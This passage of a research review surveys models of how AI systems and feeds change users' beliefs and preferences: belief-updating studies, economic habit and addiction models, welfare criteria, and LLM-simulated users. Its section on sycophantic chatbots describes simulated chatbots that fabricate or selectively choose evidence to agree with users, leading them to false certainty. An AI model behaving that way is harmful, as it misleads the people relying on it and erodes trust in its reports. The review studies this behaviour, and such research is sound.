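Compared with Bayes' rule, people changed their beliefs too little when they started near the middle and far too much when they started at an extreme that the evidence contradicted. Giving the evidence less weight by a single factor cannot correct both errors. On held-out data, the two non-Bayesian rules had a mean squared error of 0.0336 and captured about 91% of the predictable variation, compared with 0.0402 and 42% for the quasi-Bayesian model. A version of Inertial Updating that estimates the thresholds instead of fixing them at 50% captured 95%. But when Kovach and colleagues fitted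 the three main models to each participant separately, the quasi-Bayesian model predicted best for 38% of participants, more than either of the other two. A user model that applies one rule to everybody would therefore be wrong about many people.

It is unclear how far these results carry over to beliefs people care about. Participants typically gave their first estimate within four seconds, so someone who answered 2% may not have been very attached to that answer.

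People also left their estimate unchanged in 78.6% of cases. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) examined this in data from 240 people who used an AI for grammar, travel planning and questions about images. After each of 7,200 trials, participants learned whether the AI had been right and reported how likely it was to be right in future. In 67.3% of trials, the report did not change. For each point of change expected under Bayesian updating, reports changed by 0.49 points overall, but by 0.95 points when unchanged reports were excluded. Excluding them was likely to raise the figure, so the 0.95 doesn't show that people who changed their reports were good Bayesians.

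A user model can represent this in two steps. First, it predicts whether the report changes. In this study, the odds of a change were nearly four times as high when feedback completely contradicted the person's belief as when it matched exactly. Second, it predicts how far the changed reports move. Here, they moved about 19% of the gap between belief and feedback. The distinction can change a penalty on squared shifts even when the average shift stays the same. If all users move 2 points, the average squared shift is 4, but if a third of them move 6 points and the rest don't move, it is 12.

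However, beliefs may change even when reports don't, since people may round their answers or not bother to record a small change. Participants whose reports never changed saw feedback as surprising as everyone else's, and they ended up with less accurate views of the AI. Biswas and colleagues found no sign that need for cognition, a measure of how much people enjoy thinking, predicted whose reports stayed the same, though one might have expected this from the Elaboration Likelihood Model.

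The wording of the advice matters too. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) asked 304 people to judge factual claims and contested opinions before and after reading an AI's answer. Detailed answers, with more facts, statistics and citations, moved beliefs an estimated 3.7 points further towards the AI's position than sparse ones on a 100-point scale. Compared with hedged answers, neutrally worded ones moved beliefs 5.8 points further and emphatic ones 3.4 points further. Neutral wording also roughly doubled the odds that people changed sides, while emphatic wording had no clear effect on those odds. Detail looks like argument quality and tone like a cue, but a long list of citations can also impress people who don't read it. The experiment didn't measure how carefully people thought about the answers, so it can't separate the two routes.

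People with stronger initial beliefs moved less in this study, which seems to contradict Kovach and colleagues. This may be partly because the analysis combined cases where the AI agreed with the participant and cases where it disagreed. Someone who is already at 98 has almost no room to move when the AI agrees. People at an extreme also have to move much further to change sides than people near the middle. In the photo experiment, even people who moved 29 points were still below 50% on average. The topics may also matter, since people have less reason to defend a guess about a stranger's age than an opinion.

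Wu and colleagues also found that in 19.3% of trials, people moved away from the AI's position. This looks like the rejection described in social judgement theory, but some of it happened because people misread the AI's position. They did so in 9.8% of trials, and in three quarters of these they moved away from its actual position, compared with 13% of the other trials. A model that includes the distance between a person's position and a message's should therefore use the position the person thinks the message takes.

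### Ideal reasoners and agreeable chatbots

Even a perfect Bayesian can end up believing something false if they misjudge their source. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner et al., 2026) simulates users who start out undecided about a claim, such as that vaccines are safe. In each of 100 rounds, the user voices an opinion, choosing each side with probability equal to their current belief in it. The chatbot then has two pieces of evidence, each with a 60% chance of pointing to the truth. An impartial chatbot reports one at random, while a sycophantic one reports whatever best supports the opinion the user just voiced, fabricating evidence if necessary.

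Each report changes the user's log-odds by 0.41, so reaching 99% confidence in the falsehood takes 12 more misleading reports than accurate ones. Users almost never reached that confidence with an impartial chatbot, but half of them did when every reply was sycophantic. Even when only 10% of replies were sycophantic, significantly more users reached it than with the impartial chatbot.

Forbidding the chatbot to invent evidence reduced the problem but didn't remove it. When a user voices the false opinion, an impartial chatbot supports it 40% of the time. A chatbot that picks the more agreeable of two true items can support it 64% of the time, because at least one of the two is misleading that often. Users who suspected sycophancy and tried to infer how common it was did better, but when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, they still reached false certainty more often than with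 an impartial chatbot. At higher rates, they noticed the sycophancy and stopped trusting the chatbot. Selected true evidence misled these wary users more than invented evidence did, which Chandra and colleagues attribute to selection being harder to detect. These results all come from simulation, but they show that a user model needs to include what people believe about how the chatbot selects its evidence.

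*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) tested a related prediction on people. The 557 participants tried to find the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6, which was that all the numbers were even. Over three rounds, they stated a guess, rated their confidence and received another sequence from a chatbot. Among those whose sequences came from an unmodified GPT-5.1 model, 5.9% found the rule and average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Among those who received random even numbers, 29.5% found it and average confidence fell by 56.8 points. More people in the random group dropped out before their final confidence rating, but probably not enough to explain so large a difference.

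Batista and Griffiths also proved that if a chatbot generates examples from whatever hypothesis the user states, and users take them as unbiased evidence, individual users grow more certain while the average belief across users stays where it began. A penalty on the change in average belief since the start would not detect this, just as Kanwal and Tran's measure does not detect a feed that may push people to either extreme. If the penalty instead compared the average belief with what it would have been under an unbiased chatbot, it would be large, because the unbiased chatbot's users would have moved towards the truth.

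## Economic models in which consumption changes preferences

In the models of the last two sections, people change because of what they see or are told. Economists usually start from what people choose to consume, and they disagree about whether consumption changes tastes. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, proposed treating tastes as stable over time and much the same for everyone. They argued that when behaviour changes, economists should look for a change in incomes or prices, including implicit ("shadow") prices.

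"De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum" (Stigler and Becker, 1977) explains changes in consumption while holding tastes fixed. Its main example is music. People want music appreciation, which they produce from listening time and "consumption capital", the skill and experience they have built up by listening. A practised listener gets more appreciation out of an hour than a beginner does, so appreciation takes less time to produce with practice, and people consume more of it. With heroin, each use depletes the capital that produces euphoria, so the same euphoria takes more heroin the next time. If people's demand for euphoria barely falls as it takes more heroin to produce, they take more heroin while getting less euphoria.

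Other economists let preferences themselves change. Robert Pollak in 1970 and Carl Christian von Weizsäcker in 1971 modeled preferences as depending on past consumption, and Samuel Bowles argued in 1998 that markets and other institutions also shape them. According to a critical commentary from the Mises Institute, a free-market think tank, Stigler and Becker ruled out changes in taste by definition.

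A penalty on preference change depends heavily on whether a change is described as a shift in preferences or a gain in skill. Suppose a month of recommendations raises the value a listener gets from an hour of jazz from 1 to 1.5. This value is how much they care about music appreciation multiplied by how much appreciation an hour gives them. If they came to care more about appreciation, their preferences shifted by 0.5. If an hour now gives them more appreciation, they acquired a skill and their preferences didn't shift, but their listening log would be the same.

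Under Stigler and Becker's description, a penalty on preference change would be zero for heroin as well as for music, because neither user's tastes change. In their theory, past listening makes later listening more productive, while past heroin use makes later use less productive. A designer who accepts the theory should therefore penalise lost capital instead of shifted preferences. Stigler and Becker suggest using price to tell the two kinds of addiction apart, since demand that responds strongly to price suggests a beneficial addiction and demand that hardly responds suggests a harmful one.

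### The habit stock and rational addiction

Economists usually represent the effect of past consumption as a stock:

S(t+1) = (1 − d)S(t) + c(t)

Here c is consumption and d is the share of the stock that disappears each period. With d = 0.2 and c = 1, a stock that starts at zero reaches 4.46 after ten periods and approaches 5, where the loss of 0.2 × 5 equals the new consumption. If the person then stops consuming, the stock halves every 3.1 periods. Multiplying the stock by d gives the mere-exposure rule, except that a pause changes nothing in that rule, whereas here it counts as zero consumption and weakens the habit.

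*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) combined a stock of past consumption with foresight. Past use of an addictive good raises the value of using more of it now. If the good is harmful, the stock also lowers the person's wellbeing or earnings. People know all this and plan accordingly, so they add the future harm from increasing the stock to the market price when deciding how much to consume.

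Consuming more today raises consumption tomorrow only if the pull of the habit outweighs the growing harm. In the simplest version of the model, the condition is

(i + 2d)·g > h

where i is the rate at which the person discounts the future, g is how much a larger stock raises the value of another unit of use, and h is how quickly the harm from each addition to the stock grows. Impatient people are therefore more prone to addiction, and a habit that fades quickly is more addictive, other things equal, because its harm doesn't last.

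When past consumption raises current consumption strongly enough, there is a tipping point. Suppose d = 0.2 and a person's best plan is to consume 0.3S − 0.3, within limits of 0 and 1. A stock of 3 stays constant, a smaller one shrinks toward zero, and a larger one grows toward 5. Someone with a stock of 2 would gradually give up the habit. If a promotion pushes their consumption to 1 for just two periods, the stock rises to 3.08 and keeps growing after the promotion ends. The gap between this person and their baseline is 1.29 at the end of the promotion and eventually approaches 5. Retention is usually below 100%, but here it is nearly 400%, so a penalty calculated at the end of the promotion would miss most of the effect. Becker and Murphy use the same mechanism to explain how temporary stress, such as fighting in Vietnam, could leave someone permanently addicted, though they note that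 most veterans who became addicted there stopped after returning home.

Many people doubt that addicts foresee all this. The economist Makris objects that consumers often don't know how addictive a good will be for them. Others object that addicts say they want to stop and can't. Becker and Murphy reply that single people also say they want to marry, and that both groups mean they will act once they find a way to make the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. This reply is hard to refute using only what people say, but the theory also predicts their behavior. If people know that a good will become more expensive next month, they should start cutting down now, because a smaller habit will make it easier to adjust to the higher price.

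### An estimated model of phone use

Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021), in *Digital Addiction*, tested this prediction on about 2,000 American adults between March and July 2020. Participants installed an app that measured their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers. The researchers offered a randomly chosen quarter of them $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over a three-week period, and announced the offer three weeks before the period began. Independently, they gave 60% of participants a tool for setting daily time limits, which in most cases users could not immediately override.

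The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Use was still 19 minutes a day lower than in the control group in the three weeks after the payment ended, and 12 minutes lower in the following three weeks. This persistence, which people predicted fairly accurately, is evidence of habit formation. But before the payment began, they cut their use by only about 2 minutes a day, whereas the model with full foresight predicts a cut of 16. They seem to have understood that their use was habit-forming but ignored this when deciding how much to use. This is a problem for Becker and Murphy's model and for anyone who would infer foresight from users' stated expectations.

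The time limits reduced use by 22 minutes a day over twelve weeks. People had no incentive to set them, but 78% set limits that restricted their use and kept them to the end. On average they would give up $4.20 to keep the time-limit tool for another three weeks, whereas a rational addict has no reason to pay to restrict their own future choices.

The researchers therefore added temptation to the model. Seen in advance, the value of x hours of use a day is

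(η/2)x² + ζxs + φs + (ξ − p)x

where s is the habit stock, p is the price, ξ is the person's underlying demand, η is negative and makes each further hour worth less, ζ is how strongly the habit raises the value of use, and φ is the direct effect of the habit on wellbeing. When the moment comes, people choose as if each hour were worth γ more. The stock follows s(t+1) = ρ(s(t) + x(t)), with periods of three weeks. If people ignore the future effects of their habit, as they nearly did, they choose

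x = k·s + (ξ + γ − p)/(−η), with k = ζ/(−η)

| Quantity | Estimate | Evidence used |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the habit that survives three weeks (ρ) | 0.30 | How quickly the payment's effect faded |
| Extra use per unit of habit stock (k) | 1.15 | How much of the effect outlasted the payment |
| Fall in value per extra daily hour (−η) | $2.68 | The response to $2.50 an hour |
| Temptation (γ) | $1.09 an hour | The effect of the limits |
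| Share of temptation people fail to foresee | 25% | The control group's underestimates of its future use |
| Share of habit formation people ignore when choosing | 90% | The weak response before the payment began |

Temptation increases use by more in the long run than the initial effect of the limits, because the extra use strengthens the habit. At a steady level of use, the stock is ρ/(1 − ρ), or 0.43, times that level, so the habit generates 1.15 × 0.43 = 0.49 minutes of use for every minute. In their first three weeks, the limits cut use by 24.3 minutes a day. Dividing this by 1 − 0.49 gives a long-run effect of about 48 minutes, or 31% of the 153 minutes participants spent on these apps at the start. Allcott and colleagues attribute this share of use to self-control problems.

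Half of the 48 minutes thus comes from the model's extrapolation. If the model were right, the effect of the limits should have grown as habits weakened, but it shrank slightly. People may have lost the motivation to use the limits, or habits may respond differently to limits than to payments. The sample was also self-selected, although weighting it to resemble American adults raised the estimate, as did most of the researchers' alternative assumptions.

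The experiment changed the price of using the apps and people's ability to restrict themselves, but not the feeds. The larger gap for a penalty on a recommender is that the model has no variable for what a feed shows, so it can't predict whether a new ranking algorithm would raise temptation, strengthen the habit or simply offer better videos. In *Digital addiction*, a policy brief based on the same data, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) call for research that distinguishes addictive features from merely engaging ones. They call a feature addictive if users would choose in advance not to have it, even though they use it in the moment, and engaging if it makes them want to allow themselves more use in future. Both kinds increase time on the platform. The brief also notes that short-form video has grown dramatically since the experiment and that the model leaves out how one person's use draws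 in others.

No one seems to have estimated a comparable model of chatbot users yet, but some of the evidence resembles what Becker and Murphy describe. In their theory, harmful addictions combine reinforcement, in which use leads to more use, with tolerance, in which the same amount satisfies less. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, the warm chatbots' lead in engagement ratings shrank while users' wish for companionship grew. But the trial wasn't designed to estimate a habit stock, and novelty wearing off could also explain the falling ratings. Paying some users to talk to a chatbot less for three weeks, and then measuring how quickly their use returned, would provide the data needed to estimate a habit stock.

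### Choosing what to want

Habits build up as a by-product of consumption. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) instead models people as choosing the worldview through which they judge their experiences, and they have a reason to choose one that makes their life look good. Carroll and colleagues based their simulated users on this theory.

A worldview w is a mixture of pure outlooks, with weights that add up to 1. If outlook j values an action x at u_j(x), the person values it at

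U(w, x) = Σ_j w_j·u_j(x)

At each step, the person chooses an action and the worldview they will have at the next step. They judge the whole course by

V(t) = U(w(t), x(t)) + Σ_k δ^k [ (1 − λ)·U(w(t+k), x(t+k)) + λ·U(w(t), x(t+k)) ]

where the sum runs over all future steps and δ discounts them. The two terms in brackets value the same future action twice, once through the worldview the person will hold by then and once through the one they hold now. The weight λ determines how much the present worldview counts, so a low λ means a flexible mindset. Nobody can bind their later selves, who will act on whatever worldview they have.

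Liu (2026), in *Persistent mixed worldviews in the theory of chosen preferences*, gives a small example with two outlooks and three actions. Applied to a news feed, it might look like this:

| | Neutral programme | Left-wing channel | Right-wing channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value in the left-wing outlook | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Value in the right-wing outlook | 0 | −3 | 1 |

Someone who holds both outlooks equally values each partisan channel at −1 and watches the neutral programme. If they became wholly left-wing, they would watch the left-wing channel and value it at 1, but their present self values that future at −1. Conversion is therefore worth (1 − λ) − λ = 1 − 2λ per step, compared with 0 for not converting. They convert to one side or the other after one step if λ is below 0.5, and stay with the neutral programme forever if λ is above 0.5.

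The second result disproves a conjecture by Bernheim and colleagues that people with inflexible mindsets always end up with a pure worldview. But the result depends on both outlooks valuing the neutral programme exactly equally. Liu proves that if every action has a single outlook that values it most, any stable pattern of choices eventually leads to a pure worldview. When the outlooks value the neutral programme only slightly differently, reaching a pure worldview can take so long that researchers would probably see no change in viewing during a study of any fixed length. A modeller could therefore fit a year of behaviour almost perfectly and still be wrong about the person's eventual worldview.

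The example also shows how a feed could change someone's worldview without trying to persuade them. Suppose λ is 0.8 and the platform drops the neutral programme. Only partisan channels remain, so keeping a balanced outlook is now worth −1 per step, while converting is worth 1 − 1.6 = −0.6, and the person takes a side. Although they chose the new worldview, the change is still an induced shift, because they would have kept the old one if the platform had kept the programme.

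Estimating such a model would be difficult because it requires comparing levels of satisfaction across outlooks. Adding 1 to every value in the left-wing row wouldn't change which channel a left-wing person chooses, but it would make the left-wing outlook more attractive to adopt. Choices among channels alone are therefore not enough to estimate the added constant.

### Judging welfare when preferences move

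If tastes are fixed, every outcome can be evaluated with one utility function. Stigler and Becker conclude that a heroin user who accurately foresaw the consequences is better off than if someone had prevented the use, and Becker and Murphy say that unhappy addicts would be even unhappier without the addictive good. On this view, there is no basis for penalizing changes to people that they foresee. A penalty could still apply to harm they failed to foresee, and the phone experiment suggests such harm may be common.

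Allcott and colleagues judge use against what people would choose for themselves in advance. Charging $1.09 for each hour would reduce participants' use to that level, so a designer could subtract that amount from a system's reward for each hour of engagement. The user loses less than $1.09 per excess hour, because the loss rises from almost nothing on the first excess minute to a rate of $1.09 an hour on the last. Ignoring the long-run effect of habit, the average loss is half of that rate on 24.3 excess minutes a day, or 22 cents a day. In this model the loss in dollars equals 1.34 times the square of the excess hours, so doubling the excess quadruples the loss. A penalty proportional to the excess would therefore charge too much for small excesses or too little for large ones.

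Even this calculation leaves out φ, the direct effect of the habit on wellbeing, which the experiment couldn't identify. After a year of lighter use, people might enjoy the peace of mind or miss their friends online. Excess use also doesn't mean that people would be better off without the apps. The 2026 brief estimates that self-control problems cause an annual loss of about $20 billion across the United States, and cites estimates that individual platforms provide benefits of $50 billion to more than $300 billion a year.

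The criterion also assumes that the self who sets the limit has more authority than the self who wants to keep scrolling. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, criticise behavioural welfare economics for reasoning as if each person contained a rational agent whose true preferences are hidden by psychological errors. If no such agent exists, an estimate of the "undistorted" preference may not describe a preference that anyone holds.

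*Toward Choice-Theoretic Foundations for Behavioral Welfare Economics* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2007) extends choice-based welfare analysis to people who choose inconsistently, without looking for hidden preferences. Roughly, one option counts as better than another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available. A penalty based on this criterion would apply when the earlier and later selves both reject what the system did. It would not apply to Bob, the convert to conspiracy theories, because his two selves choose differently.

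Another option is to ask people which preferences they want to have. *Mistakes or Reflexive Preferences* proposes using these second-order preferences to refine welfare rankings, since they show what people identify with and who they wish to become. There would then be no penalty for the change in a listener who is glad to have learned to love jazz, but there would be one for the change in a viewer who wishes they didn't crave outrage. The designer would have to record the answers before the system had much influence, because a feed that can change people's preferences may also change which preferences they want to have.

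Robert Sugden's opportunity criterion values people's access to options they might want, rather than the satisfaction of their preferences. *The view from manywhere* extends the criterion to people whose preferences depend on context. A penalty based on it would apply when a system narrows the options users can reach, but would ignore changes in what they like. In the news example, dropping the neutral programme would incur the penalty even for viewers who had already taken a side and no longer missed it. A feed that kept the programme within easy reach but talked everyone out of watching it would incur no penalty.

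## How language models are used to simulate users

The models described so far work on numbers, so a designer who wants to predict how a chatbot's message will affect someone must first turn the message into a position, a quality or a price. A language model can process the message as written, so researchers prompt language models to simulate users. They give the model a description of a person and whatever the AI system shows that person, and the model outputs what the person might answer, choose or write next.

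Simulated users are attractive for estimating induced change because a researcher can run one copy of a simulated person under the policy and another under the baseline, ask both the same question afterwards, and subtract one answer from the other. This is impossible with a real person. Simulated users are also cheap, and fatigue doesn't affect their answers. Researchers can even expose them to a feed built to radicalise its audience. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction of human social media reactions* (2026) mentions this use, for stress-testing platform designs when experiments on real users would be unethical.

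### Four ways to build a simulated user

The simplest method is to prompt a model with a person's demographic traits. *Synthetic replacements for human survey data* (Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues, 2024) used the traits of real respondents to American election surveys in 2016 and 2020. It gave ChatGPT 3.5 a few lines describing each respondent, told it to adopt that persona, and asked how it felt about various social and political groups. The model answered on the survey's scale.

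A richer prompt contains what one particular person has said. A simulation of one real person is often called a digital twin. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024), an AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. Each prompt contains one person's transcript (6,491 words on average), an instruction to imitate that person, and up to four questions. Some answers are in the transcript, and the model has to infer others. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no workplace supervisor. Other researchers use earlier survey answers instead of interviews. *Twin-2K-500* (Toubia, Gui and colleagues, 2025) provides over 500 answers from each of more than 2,000 people, covering personality, reasoning and economic choices.

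Fine-tuning changes the model so that, given a description of a person and the material they saw, it assigns a higher probability to the answer they gave. *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (Kolluri, Wu and colleagues, 2025) used 2.9 million responses from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. On studies left out of training, the fine-tuned model's predictions matched the distribution of human answers better than the original model's did, by 26% in one version of the paper and 36% in the other.

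Hybrid methods combine a language model's output with statistics from outside the model. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) starts with a conventional statistical estimate and has a language model adjust it. For held-out questions from familiar surveys, about 4.5% of the predicted answers would have to move to another option to match the real distribution, compared with 5.1% for a statistical model alone. On new questions the figure was 4.7%, worse than the 3.3% and 3.7% for two models run through a provider's interface. *Uncovering Salience-Driven Dynamics in Consumer Confidence with Generative Social Simulation* (2026) instead has language models answer as survey respondents and combines the answers using the survey's population weights.

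Both of these hybrids keep facts about groups outside the language model. For a penalty, the designer would instead keep the simulated person's own state there. Suppose that state is agreement of 40 on a 100-point scale. The language model reads a chatbot's message and rates the message's position at 80, an explicit rule moves the person a tenth of the way from 40 to 80, and the language model then writes the reply of someone at 44. The designer can read off the 4-point shift and fit the rule to data, but must choose the rule, which raises all the difficulties described in the previous sections. When a user is simulated by prompting alone, the only record of change is the growing transcript, and the designer has to ask the simulated user what it now thinks.

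### Three things a simulation can get right

A simulation can match a group's average answer, a treatment's average effect, or one person's response. Suppose two users rate their support for a carbon tax at 30 and 70, and talking to a chatbot would move the first to 50 and leave the second at 70. A simulator that outputs 50 for both users without the chatbot and 60 for both with it matches the average answers and the average effect of 10 points. But it predicts a shift of 10 points for each user, when the true shifts are 20 and zero. Another simulator that outputs 80 for both users without the chatbot and 90 with it also matches the average effect, but gets the average answers and the individual shifts wrong.

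Errors about individuals can cancel in an average, so a model can be accurate about a group without being accurate about its members. Individual responses, which are often required to calculate a penalty, are the hardest of the three to predict. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) therefore recommends evaluating aggregate effects and individual responses separately.

Even the average of simulated answers is often wrong. In the Pew Research Center report *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, Chapekis, Lau and colleagues (2026) found that surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly, and that errors were especially common for Republicans and Black adults. According to its chapter on replicating public opinion, simulated respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and gave some answers almost unanimously. Richer prompts helped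 in the study by Park and colleagues, where average answers were off by 0.31 standard deviations with demographic prompts and by 0.16 with prompts that combined interviews and survey answers. The simulated answers also varied too little from person to person, with 70% of the real spread under demographic prompts and 87% under combined ones.

Simulations have done better at ranking treatments. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues (2024) prompted GPT-4 to answer as representative samples of Americans in each condition of 70 survey experiments, then compared the conditions. Across 476 effects, with 105,165 human participants, the simulated and real effects correlated at 0.85. The published version, *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026),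 covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants and reports that the simulations were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Correlations were lower for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which test many treatments at once, but were still comparable to those for pooled expert forecasts.

But a correlation does not measure the size of effects. If a simulator made every effect five times too large, the correlation could still be perfect, but a penalty proportional to the simulated effect would be five times too high. Ashokkumar and colleagues found that GPT-4 systematically overestimated effects. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran on both people and simulations, the combined prompts produced effects that correlated at 0.92 with the human ones but were typically 4.9 times as large. With demographic prompts, they were 8.2 times as large. One of the five treatments had almost no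 effect on people, yet it had significant effects in opposite directions in the simulations built from demographics and those built from survey answers.

Simulations also seem worse at predicting interactions, where an effect depends on another factor, than at predicting main effects. *The AI interviewer* describes a replication by Cui and colleagues of 154 psychology experiments, in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. A designer needs to know about interactions if, for example, a message persuades anxious users but not others.

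### Predicting one person

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of digital twins so far. It compared the answers of people from the *Twin-2K-500* dataset with those of their twins in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article. The 1,784 people who took part could each join several studies, for a total of 13,506 participations.

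For each outcome, the researchers correlated people's answers with those of their twins. The average correlation was 0.20, which means that the twins' answers account for about 4% of the variation between people. The correlation was 0.145 for demographic prompts and 0.08 for a prompt with no information about the person. The full twins' answers were not significantly closer to people's actual answers than those of the demographic twins. Different base models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and a version fine-tuned on the dataset gave similar results, with the best variant reaching 0.23. Centaur, a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to predict human behaviour, did no better than GPT-4.1 as a base model.

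The interview study looks much more encouraging. An early version became known for the finding that interview-based agents matched people's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey, 85% as well as people matched their own answers two weeks later. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5 and includes some useful comparisons:

| Method | Share of answers that match the person's |
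|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| Always the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Prompt with demographics | 60.4% |
| Prompt with interview | 69.4% |
| Prompt with interview and survey answers | 72.8% |
| Decision trees trained on other people's answers | 72.6% |
| Fine-tuned model with demographics | 62.2% |
| Fine-tuned model with interview and survey answers | 75.2% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% |

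The interview prompt now scores 87% relative to people's own consistency, but always giving the most common answer scores 75%, so a score like 85% is weaker evidence that a simulation captures individual differences than it seems. Rich information about a person still helps. The combined simulation agreed with the person 73% of the time and with a simulation that knew nothing about them 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the people they represented. Decision trees do as well as the best prompt, but they and the fine-tuned models need other people's answers to the question being predicted, which nobody has for a policy that hasn't been tried.

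The two studies probably got different results mainly because they asked different kinds of questions. General Social Survey questions mostly concern settled attitudes and circumstances, which other attitudes and a life story help to predict. Peng and colleagues asked many questions about unfamiliar material. In Park and colleagues' economic games, played for real money, the extra information didn't help either. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average error was 0.29 with combined prompts and 0.27 with demographics, while predicting the average choice for everyone gave 0.28. The simulated players were more rational than the real ones. Responding to a new feed is arguably more like these tasks than like answering a question about religion, although neither study measured change in a person over time.

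Both sides of this debate have a financial interest in its outcome. Three of the interview study's authors have since co-founded a company that develops simulations of people. Verasight, which has published several critical tests, sells surveys of real people.

### When the answers are in the training data

A test is contaminated if its materials or results were in the data that trained the model. The model may then reproduce a published finding without being able to predict behaviour. Peng and colleagues found a clear example when they tested digital twins, which are language models set up to simulate particular people, for the default effect, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. The twins showed a strong default effect in a classic version of the experiment but none in a new version. Testing only the classic version would have made the twins appear to share this human bias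 more generally.

The first evaluation of *Twin-2K-500* is open to this objection because it used well-known experiments. Even on these, the twins reproduced only about half the effects. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* reuses that dataset and acknowledges that nobody outside the companies that built the models can determine whether they were trained on the tasks. Ashokkumar and colleagues can answer the objection better, because GPT-4's predictions remained highly correlated with the results of studies that had not been published or posted by its training cutoff.

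Simulated opinion polls show a similar pattern. The Verasight report *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns) found that synthetic respondents came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump but were up to 12.8 points off on newer or less prominent questions. This could be because the models had memorised earlier polls, or because party loyalty makes approval of a president easy to predict. Forecasting elections before they happen rules out memorised results. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* found that the typical error in the winning margin across 14 races was 8.3 points for synthetic data and 6.4 points for polling averages.

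Contamination can also come from the prompt if the interview already contains the answer to a test question. Park and colleagues screened 54,694 pairs of interview and survey questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions.

### Real and simulated users side by side

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared people with simulations of them in the setting closest to a chatbot designer's. In 2025, they brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated chatbots two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, one had a profile of the person in its prompt, one was fine-tuned on everyone's earlier ratings, and one was fine-tuned on everyone's ratings and personalised using that person's own. People liked the two fine-tuned models best, with the personalised one slightly ahead.

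GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics, a description of their values and a statement of how they wanted AI to behave. These profiles were two years old, but 92% of participants agreed that their statement still reflected what they wanted. In one condition, the simulated user read the person's real conversations and ranked the four chatbots. In the other, it had its own conversations before ranking them.

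| | Simulation reads the real conversations | Simulation holds its own | Person's ratings against their own ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with people's overall preferences | 0.99 | 0.98 | – |
| Agreement with the individual's ranking (Kendall's τ) | 0.22 | 0.11 | 0.57 |
| Identifies the individual's favourite | 40.1% | 32.3% | 68.8% |

Kendall's τ is the share of pairs ranked in the same order minus the share ranked in the opposite order, so a τ of 0.11 means agreement on about 56% of pairs, compared with 50% for guessing. The correlations in the first row are based on only four chatbots, so they are weaker evidence than they look. The simulation given the real conversations also ranked the top two chatbots in the wrong order.

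Position bias helps explain why the same rankings were good in aggregate but poor individually. Simulated users who held their own conversations ranked the first chatbot in the list best 44.9% of the time and the last one 7.2%. People showed only a slight preference for the last. Because the researchers shuffled the order, the bias favoured each chatbot equally often and cancelled out across hundreds of trials, but it still made individual rankings less accurate.

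When asked to discuss something controversial or important to them, simulated users tended towards standard debates such as universal basic income, while people also brought up abortion, Israel and Palestine, and recent news. Simulated users wrote polished prose and flattered the chatbots, which in turn were more sycophantic with them than with people. A designer who tests a policy on simulated users therefore sees different chatbot behaviour from what the public will see.

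Real and simulated users also responded differently to the chatbot. When it behaved more like a companion, real users tended to do the same in their next message. Simulated users behaved more like companions from the start, and the chatbot's companion-like behavior did not predict any increase in theirs. A penalty based on these simulated users would therefore have missed a response that appeared in the real conversations. GPT-4o with a short profile is a basic simulator by current standards, and *PRISM-X* mentions newer ones trained to represent a user's hidden states.

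## Whether simulated people change their minds as real people do

A simulated user can help estimate how an AI system shifts one person's preferences or beliefs only if it changes when that person would, in the same direction and by the same amount. Until recently, researchers mostly checked simulations of opinion change against outcomes for whole groups.

### The same comments, read by people and by models

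In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 British adults for their stance on universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football and weight-loss drugs such as Ozempic. Participants answered on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). They gave their stance on each topic before and after reading three comments about it from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions.

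Six language models simulated every participant. Each prompt contained the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and real starting stance, along with the comments they had read. The model had to give the person's final stance.

| Model | Average difference (person minus simulation) | Average size of error |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.02 | 0.64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −0.06 | 0.68 |
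| GPT-5.2 | 0.07 | 0.73 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.06 | 0.74 |
| GPT-5-Mini | 0.01 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.12 | 0.90 |

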